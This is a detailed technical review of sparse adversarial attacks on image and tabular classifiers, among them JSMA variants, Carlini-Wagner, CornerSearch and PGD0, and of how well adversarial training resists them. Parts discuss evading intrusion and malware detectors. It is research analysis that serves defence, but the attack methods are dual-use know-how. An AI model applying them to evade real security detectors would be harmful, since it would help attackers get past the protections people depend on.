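| Attack | MNIST: easiest / random / hardest | CIFAR-10: easiest / random / hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack | 8.5 / 16 / 33 | 5.9 / 13 / 24 |
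| JSMA-Z (logits) | 20 / 56 / 180 | 20 / 58 / 150 |
| JSMA-F (probabilities) | 17 / 45 / 100 | 25 / 110 / 240 |

Every attack succeeded every time, except JSMA-Z on the hardest MNIST targets, where it succeeded 98% of the time. For random targets, the better version of JSMA changed about three times as many pixels as the l0 attack on MNIST and over four times as many on CIFAR-10. JSMA's pixel counts are therefore a poor estimate of how many pixels an attacker needs to change, even on undefended networks.

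The network classified only 80% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. An image that it already gets wrong needs no change for the easiest target, which lowers the easiest-target averages for all three attacks. Carlini and Wagner mention counting both whole pixels and separate colour values when they compare with JSMA, but they report one number per case without identifying the unit.

Their figures don't settle the choice between logits and probabilities either. For the easiest MNIST target, JSMA-F changed 17 pixels, close to Wiyatno and Xu's 17.9, but JSMA-Z changed only 20, far fewer than Wiyatno and Xu's 52.0. On CIFAR-10, logits even did better than probabilities.

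The l0 attack always succeeded on ImageNet. It changed 48 pixels on average for an untargeted attack, 410 for a random target and 5,200 for the class the network considered least likely. The 410 pixels are about 0.5% of the image, compared with 2% for the 16 pixels it changed for a random target on MNIST. The attack also always succeeded on distilled networks, with only slightly more changes than on ordinary networks (19 pixels instead of 16 for a random MNIST target).

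In the black-image experiment by Papernot and colleagues, some of JSMA's results looked like the target digit. When Carlini and Wagner repeated it with their stronger search, their attack changed fewer pixels and none of the digits were recognisable. An attacker evidently doesn't need to draw the digit, and JSMA's recognisable strokes came partly from changing more pixels than necessary.

### Choosing the class and direction during the attack

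JSMA requires the attacker to choose a target class and to decide beforehand whether to brighten or darken pixels. Wiyatno and Xu removed these requirements one at a time. Their non-targeted JSMA stops as soon as the classifier gives any wrong label. It swaps the two saliency maps and applies them to the true class, so brightening a chosen pair of pixels lowers the true class's score and raises the sum of the other classes' scores.

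At each step, Maximal JSMA scores every pixel pair for every class, including the true one, for both increasing and decreasing the pixels, and makes the change with the highest score. With ten classes, it considers ten times as many combinations of pair and class as ordinary JSMA. When the steps are small, a pixel could swing back and forth forever, so the attack records each pixel's last change and stops considering a pixel once it reverses direction.

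Wiyatno and Xu tested these variants on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures the same size as MNIST digits. All the attacks except Maximal JSMA could only brighten features. Success rates were at least 99.9% throughout, and the average number of changed features was as follows.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA on probabilities, easiest target | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
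| Non-targeted JSMA on probabilities | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Maximal JSMA on probabilities | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| JSMA on logits, easiest target | 52.0 | 45.1 | 42.2 |
| Non-targeted JSMA on logits | 20.0 | 19.6 | 22.6 |
| Maximal JSMA on logits | 15.3 | 22.0 | 25.7 |

The targeted rows make ordinary JSMA look better than it is, because the attacker has to try all nine targets to find the easiest, while the other two attacks run once. Non-targeted JSMA saves those eight extra runs and changes only one to three more features when it uses probabilities.

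With logits, making the attack untargeted cuts the number of changed features by about half or more. A plausible reason is that the derivative of the true class's logit, previously one of nine terms in a sum, becomes one of the two factors in the score, so it has more influence on which features the attack changes.

At each step, Maximal JSMA has every option that the other attacks have, but on CIFAR-10 it changed more features than non-targeted JSMA with either kind of score. Evidently, choosing the highest-scoring change at one step does not always lead to the attack that changes the fewest features.

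Wiyatno and Xu also tried steps of 0.1 instead of 1 and capped the change to each pixel at 0.5. Maximal JSMA on probabilities then changed about twice as many MNIST pixels (31.5 instead of 14.9 on their baseline network), while the l2 size of the change fell from 3.04 to 1.71. They introduced the smaller steps and the cap together, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed.

### Weighting classes by probability

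Combey and colleagues returned to the targeted attack and to logits. They consider an input for which the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.50, class 2 a probability of 0.49, class 3 a probability of 0.01 and every other class zero. An attacker who wants the network to choose class 2 only needs to raise it above class 1, but JSMA gives the zero-probability classes as much weight as class 1.

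To see the effect on pixel choice, take ten classes and two pixels, and suppose that neither pixel affects the logit of class 3.

| Rate of change when the pixel brightens | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the target, class 2 | +2 | +2 |
| Logit of class 1 | −3 | +1 |
| Logits of the seven zero-probability classes, each | +0.5 | −1 |
| Sum over all classes except the target | +0.5 | −6 |
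| JSMA score | 0 | 12 |

JSMA rejects pixel A and picks pixel B, although A closes the gap between classes 1 and 2 five times as fast.

Weighted JSMA (WJSMA) multiplies the derivative of each non-target logit by the probability $p_k$ of its class:

$$S^{W}(x,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \;\text{ or }\; \displaystyle\sum_{k \neq t} p_k \dfrac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} \cdot \left| \displaystyle\sum_{k \neq t} p_k \dfrac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

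Pixel A's weighted sum is 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5, which gives it a score of 3. Pixel B's weighted sum is +0.5, which disqualifies it. The same weights appear in the derivative of the target's probability, so a feature that passes both weighted tests can't lower that probability, at least for small changes.

Taylor JSMA (TJSMA) also takes account of how far a feature can still move. It multiplies every derivative by the remaining range $1 - x_i$:

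$$\alpha_i = (1 - x_i)\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = (1 - x_i)\sum_{k \neq t} p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The score is $\alpha_i|\beta_i|$ if $\alpha_i$ is positive and $\beta_i$ negative. A pixel at 0.9 thus scores a hundredth as much as a black pixel with the same derivatives. Like JSMA, both attacks normally score features in pairs, adding up each of these quantities over the two features.

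Combey and colleagues attacked every correctly classified test image once for each wrong class, with at most 112 changed features on both datasets.

| Attack | MNIST: success | MNIST: features changed | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| WJSMA | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| TJSMA | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

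The averages cover only successful attempts. JSMA fails more often, presumably on the harder cases, so its real disadvantage is probably larger than the table shows.

JSMA's 87% success rate on MNIST is ten points below the original result with the same limit. Combey and colleagues attribute this to their better-trained network, which classified 99.98% of the training images correctly, compared with 98.93% for the original. On a second, less accurate network, JSMA succeeded 96.7% of the time and both revisions exceeded 99.5%. JSMA's success rate can therefore differ by ten points between two undefended networks of nearly the same design, so a reported drop of that size may not be due to a defence.

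The revisions save some time because they need fewer steps. Attacking 1,000 MNIST images one at a time took 3,964 seconds with JSMA, 3,092 with WJSMA and 2,797 with TJSMA. In batches of 1,000 images, all three took about 250 seconds, since a batch finishes only when its slowest image does.

The researchers also built weighted versions of Wiyatno and Xu's attacks and tried them on 1,000 images from GTSRB, a German set of colour traffic sign photographs in 43 classes. The limit was again 3.7% of the features.

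| Untargeted attack on GTSRB | Success | Features changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 | 3,604 |
| Non-targeted WJSMA | 95.31% | 17.63 | 760 |
| Non-targeted TJSMA | 96.87% | 15.86 | 660 |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 7,470 |
| Maximal WJSMA | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6,302 |
| Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack | 97.81% | 13.56 | 260,751 |

Non-targeted JSMA's running time seems a poor measure of the method. The attack took nearly five times as long as non-targeted WJSMA, but the success rates and feature counts imply about 1.3 times as many steps, if failed attempts run to the limit of 56 steps. The code probably accounts for most of that difference.

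Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the fewest features but took about three days, 41 times as long as Maximal WJSMA. On 100 CIFAR-10 images in targeted mode, it succeeded 99.89% of the time and changed 24.97 features on average, a third fewer than TJSMA did on the larger test set. It took about an hour and a half to attack one image toward all nine targets, while the weighted attacks took 100 seconds. Carlini and Wagner had estimated that their attack was only two to ten times slower than JSMA, but that was after they made the JSMA code fifty times faster. Speed ratios like these therefore depend heavily on the implementation.

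Combey and colleagues define their baseline JSMA on logits and never compare targeted WJSMA with JSMA-F, which already weights the classes by probability. A later experiment in the same paper suggests that WJSMA's weighting adds little beyond that. The researchers trained a substitute for the traffic-sign network and changed 1% of each image's features. Non-targeted JSMA fooled the substitute 65.9% of the time on logits and 75.3% on probabilities, while non-targeted WJSMA on logits reached 75.4%. TJSMA reached 78.6% on logits and 80.1% on probabilities, so its factor for the remaining range seems to be the more useful addition.

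### Greedy choices and full-range changes

With full-size steps, all these JSMA variants still stop considering a feature once they have changed it, and none checks at the end whether an early change has become unnecessary. Carlini and Wagner's attack readjusts the free pixels in every round but never unfreezes a frozen one. Carlini and Wagner describe the set of pixels it finds as minimal but possibly not the smallest.

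The JSMA variants also still use derivatives to choose full-range changes. TJSMA multiplies the derivative by the remaining range, which in effect assumes that the network responds linearly until the pixel is white. In partial support of this assumption, Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the path from a clean image to an adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9. But they tested paths to adversarial examples that their own attack had found, not the change of a single pixel from black to white.

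The Voting Folded Gaussian Attack (VFGA), by Césaire and colleagues, tests its changes before accepting them. It uses the derivatives of the probabilities to find the best single feature to brighten and the best one to darken. It then draws ten random sizes for each change, runs all twenty candidates through the network and keeps the one that gives the target class the highest probability. About a third of the draws exceed the remaining range and are set to the extreme value, so the candidates nearly always include the full change that JSMA would have made.

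VFGA reached the target in fewer than 400 steps on the ImageNet image where one-feature JSMA stalled. The same paper reports that one-feature versions of WJSMA and TJSMA also fail on that image, so better weights alone don't prevent stalling. VFGA always fooled Inception v3 on 5,000 ImageNet images with random targets, changing 2,149 features on average, or 0.8% of the image.

VFGA also removes each feature after changing it, and this seems to hurt in some cases. On a CIFAR-10 network with 95.55% accuracy, it changed a median of 174 features to reach a random target but an average of 641, because some attacks changed far more features than the median. With 100 random sizes per feature instead of ten, the average fell to 154. Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no derivatives and can replace pixels it chose earlier, succeeded on every image with a budget of 30 pixels, or at most 90 features.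 On Inception v3, Sparse-RS changed more features than VFGA, 2,899 on average, partly because it uses its whole budget on every image.

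## JSMA against adversarially trained models, dataset by dataset (2017 to 2026)

The original JSMA paper and the revisions of the attack tested ordinary networks, distilled networks and networks trained on JSMA's own output, so they don't show whether PGD training stops JSMA. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) states that PGD is the strongest first-order attack and that training with it automatically makes a model robust to weaker ones. JSMA seems to be one of these, since it uses only first derivatives, but the survey's claim rests on the PGD experiments of Mądry and colleagues, which don't cover changes as large as JSMA's.

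The ideal experiment would run one version of JSMA, with one budget, on the same network before and after PGD training and report robust accuracy both times. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, ran JSMA on PGD-trained networks for seven datasets, but they compared networks with and without PGD training by how attacks rank against each other, which doesn't show how many inputs JSMA breaks. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, reports success rates for network-intrusion detectors, but trained the defended detectors partly on JSMA examples. Neither study shows how much PGD training helps against JSMA on any dataset, so neither can be used to rank the datasets.

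The last row of the table comes from Alatawi and the other seven from Sheatsley and colleagues.

| Data | Features | Network | Training examples, largest change per feature | Published result that bears on JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | Two convolutional layers | PGD, 0.3 | Attack rankings only |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | Two convolutional layers | PGD, 0.3 | Attack rankings only |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | Deep convolutional network | PGD, 0.03 | JSMA's scoring rule does worse after training |
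| Phishing websites | 48 | One hidden layer, 15 neurons | PGD, 0.1 | Attack rankings only |
| NSL-KDD (intrusion) | 41 | Two hidden layers, 60 and 32 neurons | PGD, 0.1 | Attack rankings only |
| UNSW-NB15 (intrusion) | 48 | One hidden layer, 15 neurons | PGD, 0.05 | Attack rankings only |
| MalMem (malware) | 58 | One hidden layer, 32 neurons | PGD, 0.1 | Attacks without a loss function, like JSMA, do worse after training |
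| NF-UQ-NIDS (intrusion) | Network-flow records | Neural network and 14 conventional models | Eight attacks, including JSMA | Success rate 13% on ordinary ensembles, 0% on an adversarially trained one |

In the first seven rows, JSMA is a white-box, untargeted attack that changes one feature per step and may take up to 1,000 steps. In the last row, the attacker computes 25,653 JSMA test examples on one network and runs them against other detectors. The table is incomplete because other researchers, including some whose work Alatawi reviews, have run JSMA on adversarially trained models.

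The PGD figures are calculated from the step size and count that Sheatsley and colleagues list. The step size is 0.01 for every dataset, and the count, which they label "epochs", is 30 for MNIST and 3 for CIFAR-10. If the count means attack steps, the products are 0.3 and 0.03. These match the radii of Mądry and colleagues, whose settings Sheatsley's group say they used. The CIFAR-10 network would then have trained on three-step attacks, compared with seven steps in the original recipe.

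### An early study of digit images

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, seem at first to have the missing numbers. They trained networks on MNIST, on a greyscale version of SVHN and on notMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. For each dataset they compared ordinary training, defensive distillation, training on FGSM examples and a method they call input gradient regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss L:

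$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \right\|_2^2$$

The penalty grows with the derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and λ sets its weight. A network trained this way should react less to small changes in any pixel.

Ross and Doshi-Velez list JSMA as one of three attacks for testing these defences, but their published JSMA results cover only MNIST, and only the ordinary, distilled and gradient-regularised networks. They note that a larger study would have to include adversarial training. Even a JSMA result for their adversarially trained network would be weak evidence about PGD training, because they trained it on FGSM examples at a radius of 0.3, which is too large for FGSM training to work.

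Their experiment still helps interpret JSMA results on any defended network. If JSMA has no limit on distortion, it may succeed as often against a defended network as against an undefended one, even if the defence forces it to change many more pixels. Ross and Doshi-Velez also noticed that some of the altered images looked more like the target digit than the original. The network arguably classified those images correctly.

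To check this, they showed images to 11 people and asked for the most plausible and second most plausible label for each. Every image had fooled the network it came from. The table gives the results for the MNIST images altered by JSMA.

| Network | People chose the target as the best label | People found the network's mistake reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 23.5% |
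| Gradient-regularised | 16.4% | 41.8% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if a person gave the target as either label or thought the image unrecognisable. People saw the target digit in about one in six of the images that successfully attacked the regularised network. Such images still count as failures of the defence when accuracy is measured. The study was small, and the difference in unreasonable mistakes between the ordinary and regularised MNIST networks had a p-value of 0.07, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

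The experiment also shows why a large JSMA budget can be misleading. In the sample images that Ross and Doshi-Velez print, JSMA could change up to 25% of the pixels, or 196 on an MNIST image. That is well above the 112 pixels in the original experiment, and people misread altered digits more often in that higher range.

A small pixel budget or a small step can make a network look more robust than it is. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) ran JSMA with one pixel per step and varying step sizes, for 80 steps on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the attack could therefore change at most 80 pixels, fewer than in the original experiment. The paper reports that its defence, Jacobian regularisation, did better than three others on CIFAR-10, but claims only that it works against JSMA "in some cases". High accuracy here may mean that the network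 is robust or that each step changed a pixel only slightly. A second run with larger steps and a larger budget would help distinguish these explanations.

### PGD-trained networks on seven datasets

Sheatsley and colleagues treat every attack as a combination of interchangeable parts. They use four choices of loss function (including none), three of saliency map (including none), three norms, four optimisers and two further options that are either on or off. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 192 use the l0 norm. JSMA is one of these 192, with a saliency map, no loss function and a plain gradient step as its optimiser.

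They changed JSMA to fit this scheme. Their version needs no target and can move features in either direction. With y as the true class, the score of feature i is

$$S(x,y)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial z_y}{\partial x_i} \text{ and } \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq y} \dfrac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} \text{ have the same sign} \\[2ex] \left| \dfrac{\partial z_y}{\partial x_i} \right| \cdot \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq y} \dfrac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

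The attack changes the feature whose score is furthest from zero, and the sign of the score gives the direction. For example, a feature that lowers the true logit at a rate of 2 and raises the sum of the other logits at a rate of 3 scores 6, so the attack would increase it. A feature that raises the true logit at a rate of 1 and lowers the sum of the other logits at a rate of 4 scores −4, so the attack would decrease it if no other feature scored further from zero.

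This version also skips features already at their limit and doesn't search over pairs. Sheatsley and colleagues found it at least as effective as the original. Carlini and Wagner wrote that JSMA does much worse without pairs, but this version has more features to choose from because it can either raise or lower each one. A feature qualifies whenever changing it moves the true class's logit and the sum of the other logits in opposite directions.

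The sign test still discards useful features. Suppose increasing a feature raises the true class's logit at a rate of 1 and the strongest rival's at a rate of 5, while the other logits stay the same. The margin shrinks at a rate of 4, but the feature scores zero because both derivatives are positive.

On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues recorded the share of pixels that each l0 attack needed to change to push accuracy below 1%. The network must have been trained normally, because PGD also pushed its accuracy below 1% with an l-infinity change of 0.29. Their full list shows the effect of changing one part of JSMA while keeping the rest the same. The pixel counts are calculated from the rounded shares.

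| Attack | Share of pixels | Approximate number of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 0.17 | 133 |
| JSMA with a cross-entropy loss | 0.15 | 118 |
| JSMA with DeepFool's saliency map | 0.13 | 102 |
| JSMA with the Adam optimiser | 0.13 | 102 |
| Best l0 attack | 0.10 | 78 |

JSMA ranked about 30th among the 192 l0 attacks, even with the changes that Sheatsley and colleagues had made to improve it. The best l0 attack uses Adam, an optimiser that carries over information from earlier steps and adapts the step size for each feature. It uses no saliency map, and its loss depends on the gap between the true class's logit and the largest other logit. A network could therefore resist JSMA at a budget of 100 pixels but be fooled by a slightly different attack with the same budget.

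#### How rankings change after training

For their main comparison, Sheatsley and colleagues replaced the 1% threshold with a measure that covers every budget. At each budget, they found the lowest model accuracy that any of the 576 attacks produced. If the best attack leaves 40% accuracy at some budget and JSMA leaves 55%, JSMA's gap there is 15 points. An attack's score is the area between its accuracy curve and the curve of these lowest accuracies, so a smaller score means a better attack.

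Whether JSMA's saliency map outperforms DeepFool's on MNIST depends on the measure. DeepFool's map needed fewer pixels to reduce accuracy to 1%, but based on results over the full range of pixel budgets, the paper recommends JSMA's map for l0 attacks. JSMA's scoring rule may therefore work fairly well on easier images but waste pixels on harder ones.

Sheatsley and colleagues ranked all the attacks on an ordinary and a PGD-trained network for each dataset to see whether adversarial training changes which attacks work best. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The rankings agreed poorly on the image datasets. In the most striking example, which concerns an attacker with an l2 limit, the ten best attacks on the ordinary MNIST network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the PGD-trained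 one. An attack's record on ordinary networks may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works on adversarially trained ones.

For attacks with an l0 limit, the more weight the score gave to computing time, the more the rankings changed after adversarial training. This was especially true on image data, although CIFAR-10 was less sensitive. Time matters for JSMA because the full forward derivative takes more computation as the number of features or classes grows.

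The most direct evidence about JSMA comes from comparing attacks that differ in only one component. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, attacks with no saliency map beat otherwise identical attacks that used JSMA's map in 79% of comparisons. Sheatsley and colleagues report that adversarial training changed this figure by 29 points, so it must have been 50% on the ordinary network, since 108% is impossible. JSMA's map therefore made no overall difference on the ordinary network and was usually a disadvantage on the adversarially trained one.

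The decline was even larger for DeepFool's saliency map. Attacks without a map beat it in 30% of comparisons on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and in 74% on the PGD-trained one. PGD training seems to have made both maps less useful on this dataset. Sheatsley and colleagues also found that attacks using the cross-entropy loss did better, relative to other attacks, on the PGD-trained network. They suggest this is because the network was trained on the same loss that PGD used to generate its training examples. JSMA has no loss function, so it can't benefit from that match.

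These comparisons pool attacks with all three norms and many ways of weighing computing time, so they don't isolate JSMA with a limited number of features. But they make it more plausible that a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network may keep high accuracy under JSMA because training made JSMA's scoring rule less useful. An attack with a different rule could still find a few features that fool the network.

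Several other common causes of an artificially low success rate don't apply to this study, because the attack is untargeted, uses logits and has no small fixed budget. With up to 1,000 steps, it can reach every pixel of an MNIST image and about a third of the features of a CIFAR-10 image. Gradient masking remains possible, because all 576 attacks use the network's derivatives. If training hid the useful derivatives, all the attacks would look weaker and the effect wouldn't show in the rankings. A derivative-free search on the same networks would be a good check.

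Results on one dataset may also not carry over to another. Attack rankings under an l0 limit were similar across most of the seven datasets, but the rankings on CIFAR-10 differed from the rest under every norm. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10's larger number of features. So even if experiments clearly showed that PGD training stops JSMA on MNIST, we wouldn't know whether it does so on larger colour images.

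### Tabular data and intrusion detection

A limit on the number of changed features makes more practical sense for network traffic or malware than for photographs. An attacker may control the duration of a connection but not every other property a detector records. The datasets also have far fewer features. JSMA's original limit of 14.5% would allow only five changes in an NSL-KDD record with 41 features. The search over pairs of features, which is demanding for large images, would score only 820 pairs at the first step.

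Tabular features create a different problem, because many combinations of values are impossible. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, describe a common way to store a category such as a network protocol, using one column for each possible value, with a 1 in the correct column and 0 in the rest. Changing the category requires changing two columns, so an l0 attacker limited to one feature can't do it. Changing only one column produces a record that belongs to two categories or none.

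Silva and colleagues test five attacks. Only their version of Carlini and Wagner's attack needs gradients, so JSMA, which also needs them, isn't among the five. Their tool rounds values that must be whole numbers and restores a single active column for each categorical feature. It also lowers the score of attacks that produce impossible or implausible records. The original JSMA does none of this, so its success rate on tabular data can include records that no real connection or program would produce.

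Sheatsley and colleagues didn't enforce such rules either, and say that future studies should. Their goal was also broader than that of most real attackers. Their untargeted test counted a harmless website labeled as phishing as much as a phishing site that the network let through, but someone trying to evade a detector cares only about the second error.

On MalMem, a dataset of memory records from harmless programs and malware, attacks with the cross-entropy loss beat otherwise identical attacks without a loss function in 26% of comparisons on the ordinary network and in 69% on the PGD-trained one. JSMA uses no loss function, so this suggests, as on CIFAR-10, that it becomes a poorer test of robustness once a model has gone through PGD training. The comparison again covers all three norms, so it doesn't give the size of the effect for JSMA itself.

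#### Intrusion detectors trained on JSMA examples

Alatawi asks whether malicious records altered to fool one detector also fool others. The study uses about 6.3 million network-flow records from NF-UQ-NIDS, a collection with 20 types of attack. Normal traffic makes up 82% of the records used. The attacker computes the changes on a surrogate model, a neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The other 14 detectors include decision trees, random forests and linear models. An attempt succeeds if the detector labels an altered malicious record as normal.

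JSMA transferred poorly even before any adversarial training. JSMA and an l-infinity version of Carlini and Wagner's attack had the lowest median success rates of the eight attacks. Against ensembles of ordinary detectors, JSMA succeeded 13% of the time, compared with up to 98% for PGD and up to 95% for FGSM. A defence could hardly lower JSMA's success rate much, so a low rate after training is weak evidence that the defence worked.

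Alatawi also retrained the detectors with three classes: normal records, ordinary attacks and records altered by any of the eight methods, including JSMA. An ensemble built from LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, then reduced the success rate to zero for every method except one black-box attack, which still succeeded 27% of the time. The JSMA results for individual adversarially trained detectors appear only in a chart.

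A success rate of zero here means the ensemble recognised altered records from a known source. Alatawi also trained a classifier to identify which attack produced each altered record, and its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.94 out of 1 on JSMA records. JSMA evidently leaves a pattern that a model can learn. But the attacker didn't run JSMA again after the defence was in place. An attacker who knew about the ensemble could look for changes that avoid the familiar pattern. JSMA couldn't search a decision-tree ensemble directly, because trees provide no useful derivatives, but the attacker could get derivatives from a new neural-network surrogate trained to imitate the ensemble.

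Training on JSMA examples can also help against a new attack. On MNIST, Combey and colleagues found that JSMA and its two weighted versions were less effective against networks retrained on examples from any one of the three. Both this result and Alatawi's come from training on sparse changes, so neither supports the claim that PGD training alone protects against JSMA.

The averages in Alatawi also need caution. The abstract reports that the ensemble lowered the average success rate across all attacks from 41% to 3%, but the body of the paper gives 56% as the starting point. For the individual retrained detectors, the paper reports a fall from 56% to 25% and describes this as a reduction of 44.46%, but those figures imply about 55%. These errors don't affect the zero for JSMA, but they make the overall size of the improvement uncertain.

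Earlier intrusion detection studies suggest much the same. According to Alatawi's review, Martins and colleagues (2019) tested six classifiers against four attacks, including JSMA, and reported that adversarial training improved robustness. Rashid and colleagues (2022) also included JSMA in a study of adversarial training for attack detection in smart-city networks. Such a study would be evidence for PGD training only if it kept sparse examples out of the training set and ran JSMA directly on the trained detector, allowing only feasible changes.

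## Stronger sparse attacks on adversarially trained models (2018 to 2026)

Mądry and colleagues reported 89.3% accuracy for their PGD-trained MNIST network under the strongest l-infinity attack they tried. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) attacked the same network but allowed 15 pixels to take any value. One of their attacks made the network misclassify all 500 test images. Three other attacks with the same limit left 1.6%, 60% and 96% of the images correctly classified. Testing with only the weakest attack would have made the network seem almost immune to sparse changes.

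### Searching without gradients (2018 and 2019)

The attack that left 1.6% is the Pointwise Attack, which Schott, Rauber and colleagues introduced in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). It needs only the label the network assigns, not its logits or derivatives. It starts with an altered image that already fools the network and gradually reduces the number of changed pixels. Schott and colleagues built it to test their own defence, and concluded from their experiments that MNIST was far from solved.

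Croce and Hein's CornerSearch, which left 0%, uses the logits but no derivatives. It works as follows:

1. Change one pixel at a time to each of its extreme values. A greyscale pixel has two (black and white) and a colour pixel has eight, so this gives 1,568 trial images for an MNIST digit and 8,192 for a CIFAR-10 picture.
2. Run all the trial images through the network, and stop if one of them fools it.
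3. For each wrong class, rank the one-pixel changes by how far that class's logit ends up above or below the true class's. Make one more ranking that uses the strongest wrong class, whichever it is.
4. Draw k changes at random from the top 100 of a ranking and apply them together. Do this 1,000 times for each ranking.
5. Start with k = 2 and raise it by one until the network errs or k reaches 50.

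The draws favour changes near the top of the ranking. With N changes to draw from, the change at rank i has probability

$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}$$

so with N = 100 the best change has a probability of 1.99% and the hundredth only 0.01%.

JSMA uses a derivative to estimate the effect of turning a pixel white, whereas CornerSearch turns the pixel white and measures the effect. CornerSearch also draws each combination of pixel changes afresh, so a poor early choice can't use up the budget. However, it ranks pixels by their individual effects on the clean image, which ignores how changes interact. It also needs many trials, up to 490,000 combinations per image on a ten-class problem.

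In Croce and Hein's comparison on undefended networks, CornerSearch changed a median of seven pixels on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10, while JSMA changed 46 and 47. Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack changed a median of 44 on MNIST, although they had reported an average of 8.5 for the easiest target. Croce and Hein took the code for both older attacks from a public library and used a different network, so part of the gap may come from the implementation.

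### PGD with a pixel limit

Croce and Hein also adapted PGD to sparse changes. Their PGD₀ takes a step along the gradient of the loss and then projects the result onto the set of images that differ from the original in at most k pixels:

$$x^{t+1} = P_k\left( x^t + \eta \, \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1} \right)$$

The projection $P_k$ first moves every value back into the valid range. It then keeps the k pixels that bring the result closest to the point the step reached, and restores the others. If $x_i$ is a pixel's original value, $y_i$ its value after the step and $z_i$ that value moved back into range, the pixel's rank depends on

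$$\phi_i = (y_i - x_i)^2 - (y_i - z_i)^2$$

Suppose three greyscale pixels start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the step takes them to 0.9, 0.7 and 1.6. Their values of φ are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.13. With a budget of one pixel, the projection keeps only the change to the first. The third pixel moved as far as the first, but most of its movement was outside the valid range.

PGD₀ needs a separate run for each budget, but each run took only 0.06 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 9.8 seconds for CornerSearch. PGD₀ is therefore fast enough for adversarial training.

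### Plain, l-infinity, l2 and l0 training compared

Croce and Hein ran four sparse attacks on networks trained in different ways. They used two of their own, the Pointwise Attack, and SparseFool, which approximates the decision boundary as flat and looks for a change with a small l1 norm. The l0-trained networks learned from PGD₀ examples with up to 20 changed pixels. The attack columns give robust accuracy on 500 test images when an attack may change up to 15 pixels on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10.

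| Dataset and training | Clean | Pointwise | SparseFool | PGD₀ | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 99.17% | 25.6% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| MNIST, l-infinity | 98.53% | 1.6% | 96.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, l2 | 98.95% | 73.0% | 85.0% | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| MNIST, l0 | 96.38% | 55.8% | 63.6% | 74.6% | 39.8% |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 88.38% | 15.2% | 57.0% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 79.90% | 28.6% | 57.6% | 22.6% | 10.8% |
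| CIFAR-10, l2 | 80.44% | 37.6% | 60.6% | 25.4% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-10, l0 | 82.31% | 64.2% | 63.8% | 54.8% | 46.0% |

On MNIST, whether l-infinity training appears to help depends on the attack. Under PGD₀, robust accuracy rises from 3.6% on the plain network to 60.0% on the l-infinity-trained one, but under CornerSearch it falls from 9.2% to zero. The likely explanation is gradient masking, since SparseFool and PGD₀ depend on gradients while the Pointwise Attack and CornerSearch don't. The l-infinity-trained network is easy to fool by changing 15 pixels, but its gradients don't lead an attack to the pixels that would work.

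On the l2-trained MNIST network, by contrast, PGD₀ does better than either attack without gradients, and there is no sign that l2 training hid the gradients in the same way. The network still keeps 34.0% accuracy, some of which may be due to the limits of the four attacks.

Croce and Hein's conclusion that l-infinity training doesn't help against sparse attacks holds for MNIST but is slightly too strong for CIFAR-10. There, l-infinity training raised the lowest measured robust accuracy from 2.2% to 10.8%, more than chance would explain with 500 images. The gain is still small, and clean accuracy fell by eight points. Training on sparse changes raised the lowest robust accuracy to 46.0%.

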